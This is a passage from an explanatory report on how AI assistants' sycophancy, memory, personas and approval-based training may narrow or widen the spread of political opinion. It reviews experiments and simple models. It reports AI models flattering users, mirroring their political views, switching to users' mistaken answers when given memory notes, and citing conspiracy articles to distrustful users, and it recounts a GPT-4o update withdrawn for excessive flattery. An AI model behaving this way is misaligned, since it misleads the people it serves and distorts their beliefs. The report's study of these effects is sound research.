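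A rise of 0.1 points is only about 3% if the initial standard deviation was 3. So the spread of views fell by 5% in one experiment and rose by 3% in the other, though both figures are rough estimates. These results are much closer than the summaries "assistants bring people together" and "assistants leave them divided" suggest.

The remaining difference probably comes from political identity, from the assistants giving different users different arguments, or both. Hewitt and colleagues have published their data, so researchers could split participants by their initial views and check whether the two sides moved closer together than they did in the travel group. If so, the experiments would largely agree.

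### What happens after the conversation

Both experiments measured people's views right after the conversation. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) suggests that this can miss effects on how spread out people's views are. It followed 188 people through three phases and compared those who talked to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude with a baseline group. The conversations temporarily shifted people's values toward more personal concerns. In the second phase, how far individuals' values lay from the average did not clearly differ between the assistant groups and the baseline group. By the third phase, this distance had fallen by 8% to 22% in the three assistant groups and risen by 11.5% in the baseline group.

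People differed less in how strongly they held their values, but they still didn't rank them more alike. Ruth might still put independence first and Daniel tradition, with both ratings closer to the average than before. The groups were small, and part of the contrast comes from the unexplained rise in the baseline group, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

Most other follow-ups concern chatbots meant to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of persuasive conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested chatbots that each represented a party but took positions people didn't expect from it. One conversation reduced polarization at first, but the effect was gone by the follow-up.

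As the previous section showed, a single follow-up can fit very different long-term outcomes, which also depend on how often people return to a subject. Suppose 40% of a shift remains after a month. With the same values as before (w = 0.2 and s = 0.5, without amplification), a public that asked about assisted dying once a month would keep 94% of its original spread, however many years this went on. If the shift fades at a steady rate, about 3% a day, a public that asked every day would keep only 24%. Hardly anyone asks about assisted dying every day, but some people may discuss politics with an assistant that often.

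### Regular users

Longer experiments mostly study other outcomes. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, describe controlled studies of three to twelve weeks that measured outcomes such as loneliness, intimacy, emotional dependence and people's views of their relationships, but not their politics. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people may behave differently when they know researchers are recording their chats, and that those willing to take part may not be typical.

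The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closest to testing whether repeated agreement hardens people's views. The sycophantic assistant left users no more certain of their perspectives and made virtually no difference to their intellectual humility, a willingness to accept that one might be wrong, compared with the neutral assistant. But the neutral assistant wasn't an ordinary one, because the researchers used a second step to remove any validating language from its answers. The experiment therefore tests the effect of added affirmation and doesn't show whether three weeks with a normal product would change anyone's views.

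The research proposal *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* describes a study that could test whether chatbots moderate people's political views or mirror them. It would follow people's political attitudes over six months while they used chatbots however they liked. According to the proposal, no field experiment of this kind has adequately tested either possibility.

The largest dataset from outside the laboratory seems at first to suggest that assistants divide opinion. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied almost 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people in Reddit's main politics forum. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its vocabulary with that of speeches in Congress. They compared the three months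 before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with the same months a year earlier. Relative to the earlier year, liberals' comments became 0.0030 more liberal and conservatives' comments 0.0026 more conservative. Hostility fell over the same period.

Because most comments score close to zero, even these small shifts are enough to move a typical liberal or conservative comment into the most extreme 30% on its side, according to Wang and colleagues.

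The paper's own estimates, however, suggest that nearly all of the apparent polarization comes from the comparison year, when liberal and conservative authors' comments both moved about 0.0029 toward the center after November. After ChatGPT's launch, liberal authors' comments moved by only about 0.0001, and conservative authors' comments became about 0.0003 less conservative.

The way the researchers classified people may have caused that movement. They labeled people liberal or conservative by what they wrote between June and December 2021, which includes the "before" months of the comparison year. Some people will have written unusually partisan comments in those months by chance and then gone back to normal. That return would look like a move toward the center in the comparison year but not in the launch year, making the launch year look polarizing. Wang and colleagues found no polarization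 when they tried earlier launch dates, but that check doesn't directly test for this problem.

They also report that comments a detector judged to be ChatGPT's work were more likely to echo the post they answered. This finding depends on the detector but not on the comparison between years. It fits other researchers' findings on sycophancy. But it concerns what people posted, and someone who pastes in an agreeable reply hasn't necessarily changed their mind.

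### Conversations people have without a researcher

In both main experiments, researchers chose the subject and asked people to discuss it. Outside experiments, people seldom spend ten minutes with an assistant exploring their own views on a subject like the estate tax. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 89.5% of the messages users sent in political conversations involved looking for information, writing or working with documents. A person might ask how a court ruling affects them, or get help with a letter to a government office.

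Practical questions could weaken either effect. A user who asks how a benefit works may not reveal an opinion for the assistant to mirror, and may learn one fact and leave without hearing a general argument that could move them toward a center. When people ask for help with writing, the assistant often supplies reasons for a position the user provides. Neither experiment tested how that affects the writer's own view.

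Random assignment doesn't solve this problem. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that it measures the effect of being given a certain kind of chatbot, not the effect of what the chatbot and the user then write. In the paper's example, a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll who are both assigned an uncivil chatbot will have very different conversations, and their personalities may also affect how their attitudes change. If people who use assistants for politics in daily life ask different questions from paid participants, they will get different answers, and the average effect in an experiment may not apply to them.

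## How far memory, settings and chosen personas change the answers

In the policy experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, each assistant began with no information about the user. Someone who has used the same product for a year may get different answers, because it can draw on their earlier chats, written instructions and chosen persona. If this personalization only makes replies shorter or warmer, the assistant's default still pulls Ruth and Daniel toward the same position. If it changes which facts they read or which side the assistant takes, they no longer share that default.

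### What people choose and what they get without choosing

ChatGPT users can write custom instructions that apply to every conversation. ChatGPT also has a memory, which is on unless the user turns it off. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), a study of whether ChatGPT's answers depend on a user's politics, uses OpenAI's help pages to describe both features. Memory includes saved memories, which are details the user has asked ChatGPT to keep, and chat history, which consists of insights from past conversations. The help pages did not explain how ChatGPT selects those insights. Users can reread their instructions, but they may not know which past remarks are affecting an answer.

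Some AI assistants draw on data from outside their chats. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) note in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that Google's Gemini can use a person's web searches, and that the Meta AI app uses activity on Facebook and Instagram.

Preset personalities, such as the three styles that Microsoft's Bing chatbot has offered, are mainly meant to change an assistant's manner. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* tested whether manner affects how much an assistant shifts people's opinions. In the experiment, 1,000 people in the UK spent three to five minutes discussing a topic, such as higher taxes on the rich, with a version of GPT-5. The researchers made the assistant either outgoing or reserved and, separately, told it to argue for or against the proposal. With either personality, people's views moved toward the assistant's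 position by an average of 0.20 points on a five-point scale. This suggests that a change of manner alone has little effect on people's opinions, although the only aspect of manner the experiment varied was how outgoing the assistant was.

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, cites research by Bućan and colleagues in which the persona in a model's standing instructions, rather than the model itself, determined the answers to political questions. The same probably applies to companion characters, which people talk to as friends or partners. If a user gives a companion a conservative Catholic upbringing, it will probably express a conservative Catholic view of assisted dying.

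### A warmer tone without more agreement

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tried to separate the tone of an answer from its substance. They asked nine models the same questions with and without a description of an invented user, including details such as age, education and personality. The models got no instructions on how to use the description. Another model then compared the two answers, so a result of 50% means the description made no difference.

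For questions about personal advice, the answer written with the description was more validating than the one without it in 66% of pairs and more hedged in 70%, but it was more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 27%. The models apparently used the person's traits to suggest a different diagnosis. For Reddit quarrels in which the community had blamed the writer, the description again softened the tone but didn't change how much blame the models assigned.

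The results were different in debates, where a model argued for a position and the user then simply declared strong disagreement. The answer written with the description was more open to the user's view in 73% of pairs. Kelley and Riedl think this depends on the model's role, because an adviser uses personal details to diagnose a problem, while a debating partner uses them to find common ground. A model can take either role in a political conversation.

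They also ran ten-round debates in which one model played both sides. Giving the model a description of its opponent did not make it significantly more likely to abandon its position, but rebuttals based on the opponent's supposed personal experience did. An assistant may therefore give way when a user describes how his mother died, even if knowing his age and occupation would not change its position.

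Users may not separate tone from substance as clearly as the researchers did. Kelley and Riedl warn that people may mistake consistently warm and hedged answers for agreement, just as participants in Cheng and colleagues' research often took neutral replies as support.

### When memory increases agreement

Jain and colleagues used real conversations instead of invented people. For two weeks, 38 US college students asked a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 Mini their everyday questions, sending an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

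Adding a short memory profile drawn from a student's chats raised the rate of sycophantic replies by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 30% to about 75%), 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Adding the full conversations, which contained far more information about the student, raised the rates by only 12, 2 and 4 points. Llama 4 Scout showed the opposite pattern, and GPT-5.1's rate did not change significantly with either.

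The profile had more effect than the conversations it summarizes, perhaps because it came with an instruction to personalize the answer. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information. That would also explain why Kelley and Riedl, whose models got no such instruction, found no change in blame on similar Reddit posts. If they are right, a company's instructions for using memory affect an assistant's answers more than whether it has a memory at all.

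The details a memory omits may also matter. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, and later asked the model a related question. They counted how often a model switched from a correct answer, given without any history, to the user's wrong one. On moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time when it had the full conversation, and 41.2% of the time when it had only the notes kept by the memory tool Mem0. On scientific and medical questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%.

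The memory tools stored short statements of what the user believed and often dropped the assistant's objections. With Mem0, the rate on moral dilemmas was almost the same whether the assistant had originally supported the user (43.7%) or pushed back (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% if the user had conceded the point. The tools also helped when the user was right, leading models to correct between 72% and 87% of their initially wrong moral answers. Memory seems to make a model follow the user whether the user is right or wrong.

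*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes a similar problem in personal agents, assistants that carry out tasks and keep their own notes. An agent accepts a user's claim and writes it down, then relies on the note in a later chat without access to the original conversation. If Daniel once persuaded an agent that nearly all doctors oppose assisted dying, it might repeat this to him months later as fact. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can ignore or update a memory as well as retrieve it.

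GPT-5.1 did not become more agreeable in one study, while the closely related GPT-5.2 became much more agreeable in the other. The most likely reason is that the students' profiles described them in general terms, whereas the notes in the simulated conversations recorded the user's view on the question being asked. Neither study tested the memory built into ChatGPT or its rivals. The moral dilemmas also had answers that most people agree on, so the 41.2% figure doesn't show how often memory would change an answer about assisted dying. A model without a firm answer might follow the user more readily, or it might decline to take a side.

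### Which sources, and which side

Even one remembered sentence can change which sources an assistant cites. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, asked six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, every model got the same ten search results and, in most runs, a one- or two-sentence memory about the user. A memory that the user liked a certain publisher raised that publisher's chance of appearing among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points.

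Political identity had a smaller effect. A memory that the user was a Republican shifted the first three citations right, about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. A memory that the user was a Democrat shifted them left by even less, and that shift was not statistically clear. All six models favored left-leaning sources to begin with. GPT-6.1 Sol shifted the most, from −0.36 to about −0.12 on a scale from −1 (only left-leaning sources) to +1 (only right-leaning ones). Even this model would give Republicans slightly more left-leaning sources than right-leaning ones.

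When given a memory that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing a false claim or conspiracy theory in 54% of its answers, up from 24% without the memory. OpenAI's three models never cited these articles. An assistant may cite an article to rebut it, but the citation is still worrying because it shows the article to a user inclined to believe it. Hagar ran the models in an open test system, so the companies' own apps may behave differently.

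Timoneda's experiment tested whether an assistant's position changes as well. In 7,500 conversations with models from six developers, scripted users revealed a view through small talk, asked about a topic and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT-5.5 took positions and moved them toward whichever user was asking. Grok 4.3 moved toward conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and with almost nobody else, while Google's Gemma refused to take one with anyone. (Törnberg and Schimmel, who stated the user's politics outright, also found that models accommodate conservatives more, as the next section describes.)

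Five of the six models held the same position on climate change and Nazism whoever asked. All six went along with users' views on pineapple on pizza, so they were all able to mirror a user's opinion. Timoneda concludes that the models' restraint on politics is a policy, which a developer can change from one release to the next.

These results seem to conflict with the *Financial Times* analysis, in which assistants did not mirror users on average across 61 topics, but averages can hide mirroring. On a scale from 0 to 10, an assistant that answers 5 to everyone has the same average as one that answers 8 to Ruth and 2 to Daniel. Timoneda's conversations also covered only two contested topics, abortion and Catalan independence, and most people don't press an assistant three times for its opinion. GPT-5.5 may well mirror people on abortion when they insist on an answer, but much less on ordinary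 policy questions.

An assistant can also mirror people who never state a political view, if it can infer their politics. Jain and colleagues had two models explain a policy the government could adopt on each of ten topics, with and without a student's chat history. The students then rated how close each explanation came to their own politics. Chat history alone made no significant difference. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, students rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer on a four-point scale than when it could infer nothing. The shift is modest and concerns which policy the model chose to explain, not whether it endorsed the student's views.

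### How people respond to a like-minded assistant

In the UK experiment, people found an assistant that shared their opinion more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive than one that disagreed, but they changed their views less after talking to it. The model of the balance predicts this for mirroring without amplification, because a reply that matches a person's position gives them no different position to move toward.

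Part of the difference, however, may be a statistical artifact. People who happened to give unusually strong answers at first may have drifted back to milder ones, as in the Reddit data. That drift would make a disagreeing assistant look more persuasive and an agreeing one less so, and the experiment could not measure it because every group had an opinionated assistant. The drift does not affect the finding that people preferred like-minded assistants. That preference gives companies a commercial reason to let personalization extend to opinions.

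In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) studied groups instead of individuals, but only in a simulation where language models played both the people and the assistant. The simulated people discussed 50 controversial statements over seven rounds, in groups of four similar people or mixed groups of seven. The assistant was neutral, agreeable or disagreeable, and in some runs it had a profile of the person. The researchers measured the difference between a group's final average rating, on a five-point scale, with an assistant and without one.

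In mixed groups, a disagreeable assistant changed the average by 0.12 points without a profile and by 0.21 with one. A profile also increased the effect of an agreeable assistant, but it made no significant difference when the assistant was neutral. A neutral assistant changed the average by 0.07 points in mixed groups and by 0.12 in groups of similar people. Grisold and Schneider suggest that similar people reinforce each other's views and that a neutral assistant interrupts this.

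These figures measure the size of a change but not its direction, so they don't show whether views moved together or apart. Random variation alone would also produce some difference between two runs. The effect of the profile may be partly built in, because a language model generated the simulated person from the same kind of profile that the assistant received, whereas an assistant's memory of a real person is incomplete. Grisold and Schneider offer their results as hypotheses for later studies to test.

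### Few people who choose, many whom memory reaches

Matthews thinks few people write elaborate instructions, and probably fewer still build a character with political views, but memory takes no such effort. In a study of students by Jain and colleagues, after two weeks of ordinary chats, GPT-4.1 Mini could describe the politics of 71% of them at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 could do so for 45%. The group was small and young, but the figures suggest that memory that is on by default can reach far more people than a setting they have to find.

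The model of the balance shows why this matters. Take the earlier example, with the default at the public's average, and suppose that the one user in ten with an amplifying assistant has chosen it as a persona. After ten conversations, the spread is 0.35 times its original value among the other nine and 1.48 times among the tenth. The variance of the whole public, as a share of the original, is the weighted average of the squares:

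0.9 × 0.35² + 0.1 × 1.48² ≈ 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33

The overall spread is the square root of 0.33, or 57%. Persona users account for two-thirds of that 0.33 (0.22), and their share is larger if the people who choose such personas already hold stronger views.

Suppose that nobody chooses a persona, but memory raises the weight the assistant gives to the user's view from 0.5 to 0.9 for 70% of users. If the assistant mirrors these users without amplifying their views, their multiplier is 0.98. The table compares this case with several others. All the shares are assumptions, and users without personalization get the half-mirroring assistant in every row.

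| Who gets personalized answers | Multiplier for these users | Their spread after ten conversations | Whole public's spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | 0.35 |
| 10%, by choosing an amplifying persona | 1.04 | 1.48 | 0.57 |
| 42%, by choosing an amplifying persona | 1.04 | 1.48 | 1.00 |
| 70%, through memory that mirrors | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 70%, through memory that amplifies | 1.04 | 1.48 | 1.25 |

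Memory that only mirrors users' views preserves more disagreement across the public than an amplifying persona that few people choose, and it doesn't push anyone further from the center. The persona makes the public look more united overall, even as a minority moves away from the rest. About 42% of users would have to choose an amplifying persona to keep the overall spread of opinion from falling, which seems unlikely. Memory that amplifies views could increase the spread without users choosing anything. The most important unknown about personalization is therefore whether memory, as companies actually use it, returns people's political views in a stronger form. Studies of memory so far measure agreement or the choice of sources, and neither directly shows how much memory amplifies views.

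These calculations cover only people who ask about politics. In a September 2026 survey cited by Hagar, 11% of registered voters said they used AI chatbots for election information.

### The case for personal answers, within limits

Gârbacea argues that giving everyone the same answers also does harm. If 60% of the people who rate a model's answers prefer directness and 40% prefer careful qualifications, training on the average produces a direct model, and the 40% consistently get answers that suit them less well. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets answers that suit them badly in all three respects. A devout user who asks how to care for a dying parent may want an answer that takes her religion seriously, and a default built on other people's preferences may barely mention it. Personalization can serve her better without making anyone else's answers worse, and Gârbacea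 adds that it respects people's right to define their own values.

Critics of personalization reply that an assistant with a detailed profile of its user is better able to manipulate them. Gârbacea accepts the risk but says that a uniform assistant also influences people, by imposing the majority's norms. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a default is neutral, but it is less convincing as a defense of political personalization, because outsiders can inspect a shared default, while only the user sees the answers tailored to them. Gârbacea also acknowledges the subtler danger that an assistant may fit a person's present values so well that they never meet the challenges that would lead them to reconsider.

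Bounded personalization, which adapts style freely but keeps facts the same for everyone, is meant to keep the benefits and limit these risks. For questions about values, the safeguards would include telling users what the assistant has inferred about them and letting them correct or delete it. A diversity constraint would make the assistant show a range of viewpoints even when the user's preferences pointed to only one. Gârbacea points out that many people would want this because they don't want to live in a filter bubble.

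The experiments give some reason to think such limits can work. In Kelley and Riedl's advice questions, personal details made answers both warmer and less accepting of the user's framing, so a friendlier tone need not bring more agreement. Bensal and colleagues substantially reduced sycophancy by keeping the assistant's own replies in the memory, or by storing a summary of the whole conversation. Hagar's results, however, illustrate the problem with emphasis, since an assistant that cites different sources to a Republican may state nothing false.

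A diversity constraint would address that, but someone has to decide which viewpoints to include. If Daniel's assistant must show him the best arguments for assisted dying, the company still chooses those arguments. If the company shows the same ones to every opponent of the law, their personalized answers again contain a shared default.

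## Whether training on user approval yields mirrors, one center or several

Much of an assistant's default behavior comes from training on user approval, and memory and settings then adjust it. This training can produce an assistant that mirrors each user's views, one that has the same center for all users, or competing assistants with different centers. The result depends on whose judgments the company collects and what the model can infer about the user.

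### From compared answers to a changed model

The standard method has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. The company collects many such choices.
2. The company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score, or reward, written r.
3. The company adjusts the assistant so that its answers earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Without the penalty, the assistant could drift into strange text that happens to score well.

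Take two answers about assisted dying, L in favor of a broad law and R against any law. The reward model assumes that the chance of a rater preferring L is a logistic function of the difference between the rewards:

P(L preferred to R) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_L − r_R))

Equal rewards give 50%. If 60% of raters prefer L, the difference must be ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

For the last step, write β for the strength of the penalty. If the training works perfectly, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

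(original probability) × e^(r/β)

If the original model gave L and R equally often, the assistant's odds of giving L are 1.5^(1/β) to 1. With β at 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the assistant gives L 60% of the time, the same as the share of raters who liked it. With β at 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so nearly all users get L (98%), although only 60% of raters liked it.

The result also depends on the original model. If that model gave L only 10% of the time, the trained one would give it 14% of the time with β at 1 and 86.5% with β at 0.1. A strong penalty therefore keeps the center close to what the model learned from its training text, while a weak one moves it toward the majority of raters, who may not resemble the public.

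A compromise can beat the majority's favorite answer. Suppose five raters in eight support a broad law, and raters on each side prefer their own side's answer to the other's 90% of the time. L then beats R in 60% of comparisons. Suppose a third answer favors a narrow law with strict safeguards. Raters prefer their own side's answer to this compromise 60% of the time, but they prefer the compromise to the other side's answer 80% of the time. The compromise then beats L in 55% of comparisons and R in 65%. With β at 0.1 and all three answers equally likely at first, the trained assistant gives the compromise about 88% of the time. Pooled ratings could therefore explain why an assistant settles on a narrow law.

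### The same method with known users and separate audiences

If the reward model is given each rater's side, it can learn separate rewards for supporters and opponents. The table again uses the two answers L and R, and also shows two companies that each train on their own customers' ratings.

| Who supplies the ratings | Share preferring L | Assistant gives L, β = 1 | Assistant gives L, β = 0.1 |
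|---|---|---|---|
| All raters together | 60% | 60% | 98% |
| Supporters, with the asker's side known | 90% | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| Opponents, with the asker's side known | 10% | 10% | Under 0.1% |
| Company A's customers, 60% supporters | 58% | 58% | 96% |
| Company B's customers, 40% supporters | 42% | 42% | 4% |

Training on pooled ratings produces one center. Training on ratings labeled with each user's side produces a mirror, which gives Ruth answer L and Daniel answer R. The compromise answer loses its advantage because each side slightly prefers its own answer. When companies train on separate audiences, the result is two centers, and under a weak penalty even a mild difference between the audiences gives the companies nearly opposite defaults.

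Real training stops well short of the mathematical ideal, and raters also reward accuracy, clarity and many other qualities. But mirroring can appear even if nobody labels the raters by their views, because people often reveal their view in the question. If raters tend to prefer answers that match that view, the reward model can learn a general rule that agreement scores well, and the assistant will then agree with users on every side.

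### Evidence that raters reward agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) provided early evidence that training on user approval can lead assistants to mirror users' views. In the human comparisons of paired answers that it analyzed, matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and so did reward models trained on such choices. Raters also valued truthfulness, so their choices rewarded both truthfulness and agreement, and an assistant's behavior depends on the balance between the two.

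A change in that balance seems to have caused the best-known failure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in standard evaluations and a small trial with users, although some of OpenAI's testers thought its behavior felt slightly off.

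An example with invented numbers shows how a small adjustment could do this under the same mathematics. Suppose the main reward is 0.5 higher for an honest answer than for a flattering one, and the thumbs reward is 1 higher for the flattering one. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.4, the honest answer's total reward is 0.1 higher, and with β at 0.1 the assistant gives that answer 73% of the time. If the weight is 0.6, the honest answer's total reward is 0.1 lower, and the assistant gives it 27% of the time.

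OpenAI also said it would rely less on short-term feedback and on guesses about what users intend, according to the essay *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*. The essay argues that such guesses are especially risky in politics, where someone asking a question may be ambivalent, angry or testing the assistant. A model that uses Daniel's tone to guess what he wants to hear will drift toward agreeing with him. But the episode concerned flattery in general and doesn't show that the update changed anyone's politics.

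### Whether users want more flattery than they get

If people always preferred the more flattering of two assistants, every round of training on approval would push assistants toward flattery. Some experiments suggest that they do. Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated affirming replies higher in quality than disapproving ones, trusted the affirming chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Rathje and colleagues also found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones.

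Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants slightly preferred a standard chatbot to a more sycophantic one. After each chat, participants rated its usefulness and enjoyment from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task, a choice that had a small chance of taking effect. The sycophantic chatbot scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment. Participants were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, although this difference was only marginally significant. The differences between models were larger. GPT-5.2 scored 0.18 points higher than GPT-4o for usefulness, and participants were over five percentage points more likely to want it again.

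These findings conflict less than they seem to. Cheng et al. and Rathje et al. compared assistants that agreed with users to assistants that opposed them, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an assistant that already agreed a good deal to one that agreed even more. People may like some agreement but tire of too much, so approval would rise with sycophancy up to a point and then fall. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies have already settled near that point. If so, training on approval would keep assistants mildly sycophantic without making them steadily more so.

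The level people like best may differ between topics, though. Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks paid participants more for a better decision, so flattery could cost them money. Nobody pays Daniel for reaching the right view on assisted dying. The UK experiment on personality and opinion found that people preferred an assistant that shared their political view. Participants also judged the chatbots minutes after using them. A company that measures how often people return over several months might find a different preference from one that counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

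Small average preferences can also matter, because training magnifies them. If raters prefer the more flattering of two answers 51% of the time, an assistant that initially favored neither would give the flattering one 60% of the time after training with β at 0.1.

There is little sign so far that the market is making models more sycophantic. All 54 of the other models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested, from eight companies, raised more considerations for the user's side than against it. But sycophancy rose only slightly across models released since 2024, and chance could explain the rise (p = 0.136). If the trend continued, models would take about ten years to reach the level of the experiment's more sycophantic chatbot, which didn't push people apart. The comparison covers only first replies, written under the experiment's instructions and without memory of the user, so it could miss sycophancy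 that comes from a product's memory or builds up during a long chat.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* presents a theory of an adviser that cares about both accuracy and how its advice makes a person feel. In this theory, users who know that the advice tilts toward what they would like to believe correct for the tilt, but they still learn less because the advice depends less on the facts. Users who underestimate the tilt mistake attempts to please them for information, so their political preferences distort their factual beliefs.

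### Training two models on opposite audiences

Each company learns from its own customers, which could produce several centers even if no company wants a political product. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) studies how these differences could reinforce themselves in a "centrifugal alignment spiral". People choose assistants partly for political reasons, each assistant learns from the people who chose it, and the growing differences then influence the next round of choices.

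Their evidence on people's choices comes from an earlier experiment by several of the same researchers, in which 1,884 Americans judged the output of four AI systems and then chose which one to use, with pay for accurate answers. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties' choices was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in a later, paid one. Participants returned 71% of the time to a model they had already preferred.

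To test the effect of feedback, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models. One copy in each pair learned from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse. They used direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones without a separate reward model, with the same kind of penalty (here β = 0.1). They then gave both copies 160 survey questions that divide the parties and were not used in training.

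| Model | Questions on which the two copies differed, average of five runs |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

In all 15 runs, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular among Democrats. With gentler training, the copies of Qwen differed from each other on only 3.1% of questions, and the copies of Mistral on only 3.8%.

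The audiences were synthetic users whom a program had assigned to a party, so no person rated these answers. Each user preferred whichever available answer was most popular in that party, according to Pew surveys. A party that split 55 to 45 on a question therefore gave feedback as if it were unanimous. Törnberg and colleagues chose the 90/10 split as a stress test of whether an audience can change a model at all, not as an estimate of how divided real audiences are.

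The political distance between the copies was also smaller than the headline percentages, since many of the differing answers didn't follow party lines. An answer's partisan lean can be measured as its support among Democrats minus its support among Republicans. By a rough estimate from the figures that Törnberg and colleagues use to calibrate their simulation, this margin was on average only about 2 to 4 percentage points higher for the copy with the mostly Democratic audience.

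Feedback on some subjects also changed answers on others. When the researchers left a subject, such as foreign policy, out of Qwen's training, its two copies still differed on 34% to 40% of the questions about the omitted subject, and most of the political gap remained. In Mistral, the effect was stable mainly for economic policy and welfare, and in GPT-OSS it was inconsistent. So a company could change its assistant's answers about assisted dying by training it on ratings of answers about taxes, but the extent of the change varies by model.

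### Pooled feedback and party labels

In a test on a smaller Qwen model, Törnberg and colleagues replaced a growing share of each copy's own audience with synthetic users drawn from the whole population. Pooling the feedback in this way removed most of the divergence.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions on which the copies differed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
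| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so random variation could account for some of the differences. In a related test of how feedback accumulates, the copies differed on 20.6% of questions with 10 synthetic users per question, 26.9% with 20 and 32.9% with 50. The run with 20 users had the same settings as the 0% row of the table, where the copies differed on 31.9% of questions. Because the same settings gave results five points apart, the effect of accumulation could be partly noise. The fall from 31.9% to 3.8% is much too large for noise to explain.

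Both copies in the last row learned from the same population, so the 3.8% difference between them is a rough estimate of how much two such models differ by chance. The main experiment had no equivalent check.

Törnberg and colleagues also tested mirroring by training one copy of each model on a balanced mix of preferences. They labeled the user in each example as a Democrat or a Republican. When they later changed only the label, Mistral changed its answer on 19% to 24% of new questions, while Qwen did so on 3% to 4%. GPT-OSS's results depended on how they worded the prompt.

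Mistral had diverged least when trained on separate audiences and adapted most to the labels, and Qwen did the opposite. This hints that training pushes an assistant less toward taking one side with everyone when it can please each side separately. If so, rival products would differ less from each other, but each would answer the two sides differently, which is harder for outsiders to see. But each model had only one run of this test, so the pattern could be due to chance.

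### When small differences grow

To see what happens over many rounds, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four assistants on a political scale from −1 to +1. In every round, users tend to choose the assistant closest to their own position, and each assistant then updates its position z:

new z = z + η·(f − z) − λ·z

Here f is the average position that an assistant's users favor in their feedback, η is how strongly the assistant learns from that feedback, and λ is a pull back toward a neutral baseline. In the main simulation, small initial differences between assistants grew into lasting separation, and the assistants mostly kept their original left-to-right order. When the researchers shuffled the feedback so that each assistant learned from randomly chosen users, the separation largely disappeared, even though people still chose assistants based on politics.

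The outcome depends on α, which measures how much users care about political fit. A rough calculation shows where the threshold lies. If one assistant stands a small distance z to the right of the others, its audience leans right by about 0.41·α·z, where 0.41 is the average distance of the simulated users from the middle. Substituting this for f gives

new z ≈ [1 + η·(0.41·α − 1) − λ]·z

The difference grows only if 0.41·α is greater than 1 + λ/η. With the main simulation's values of η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, α must exceed about 2.9.

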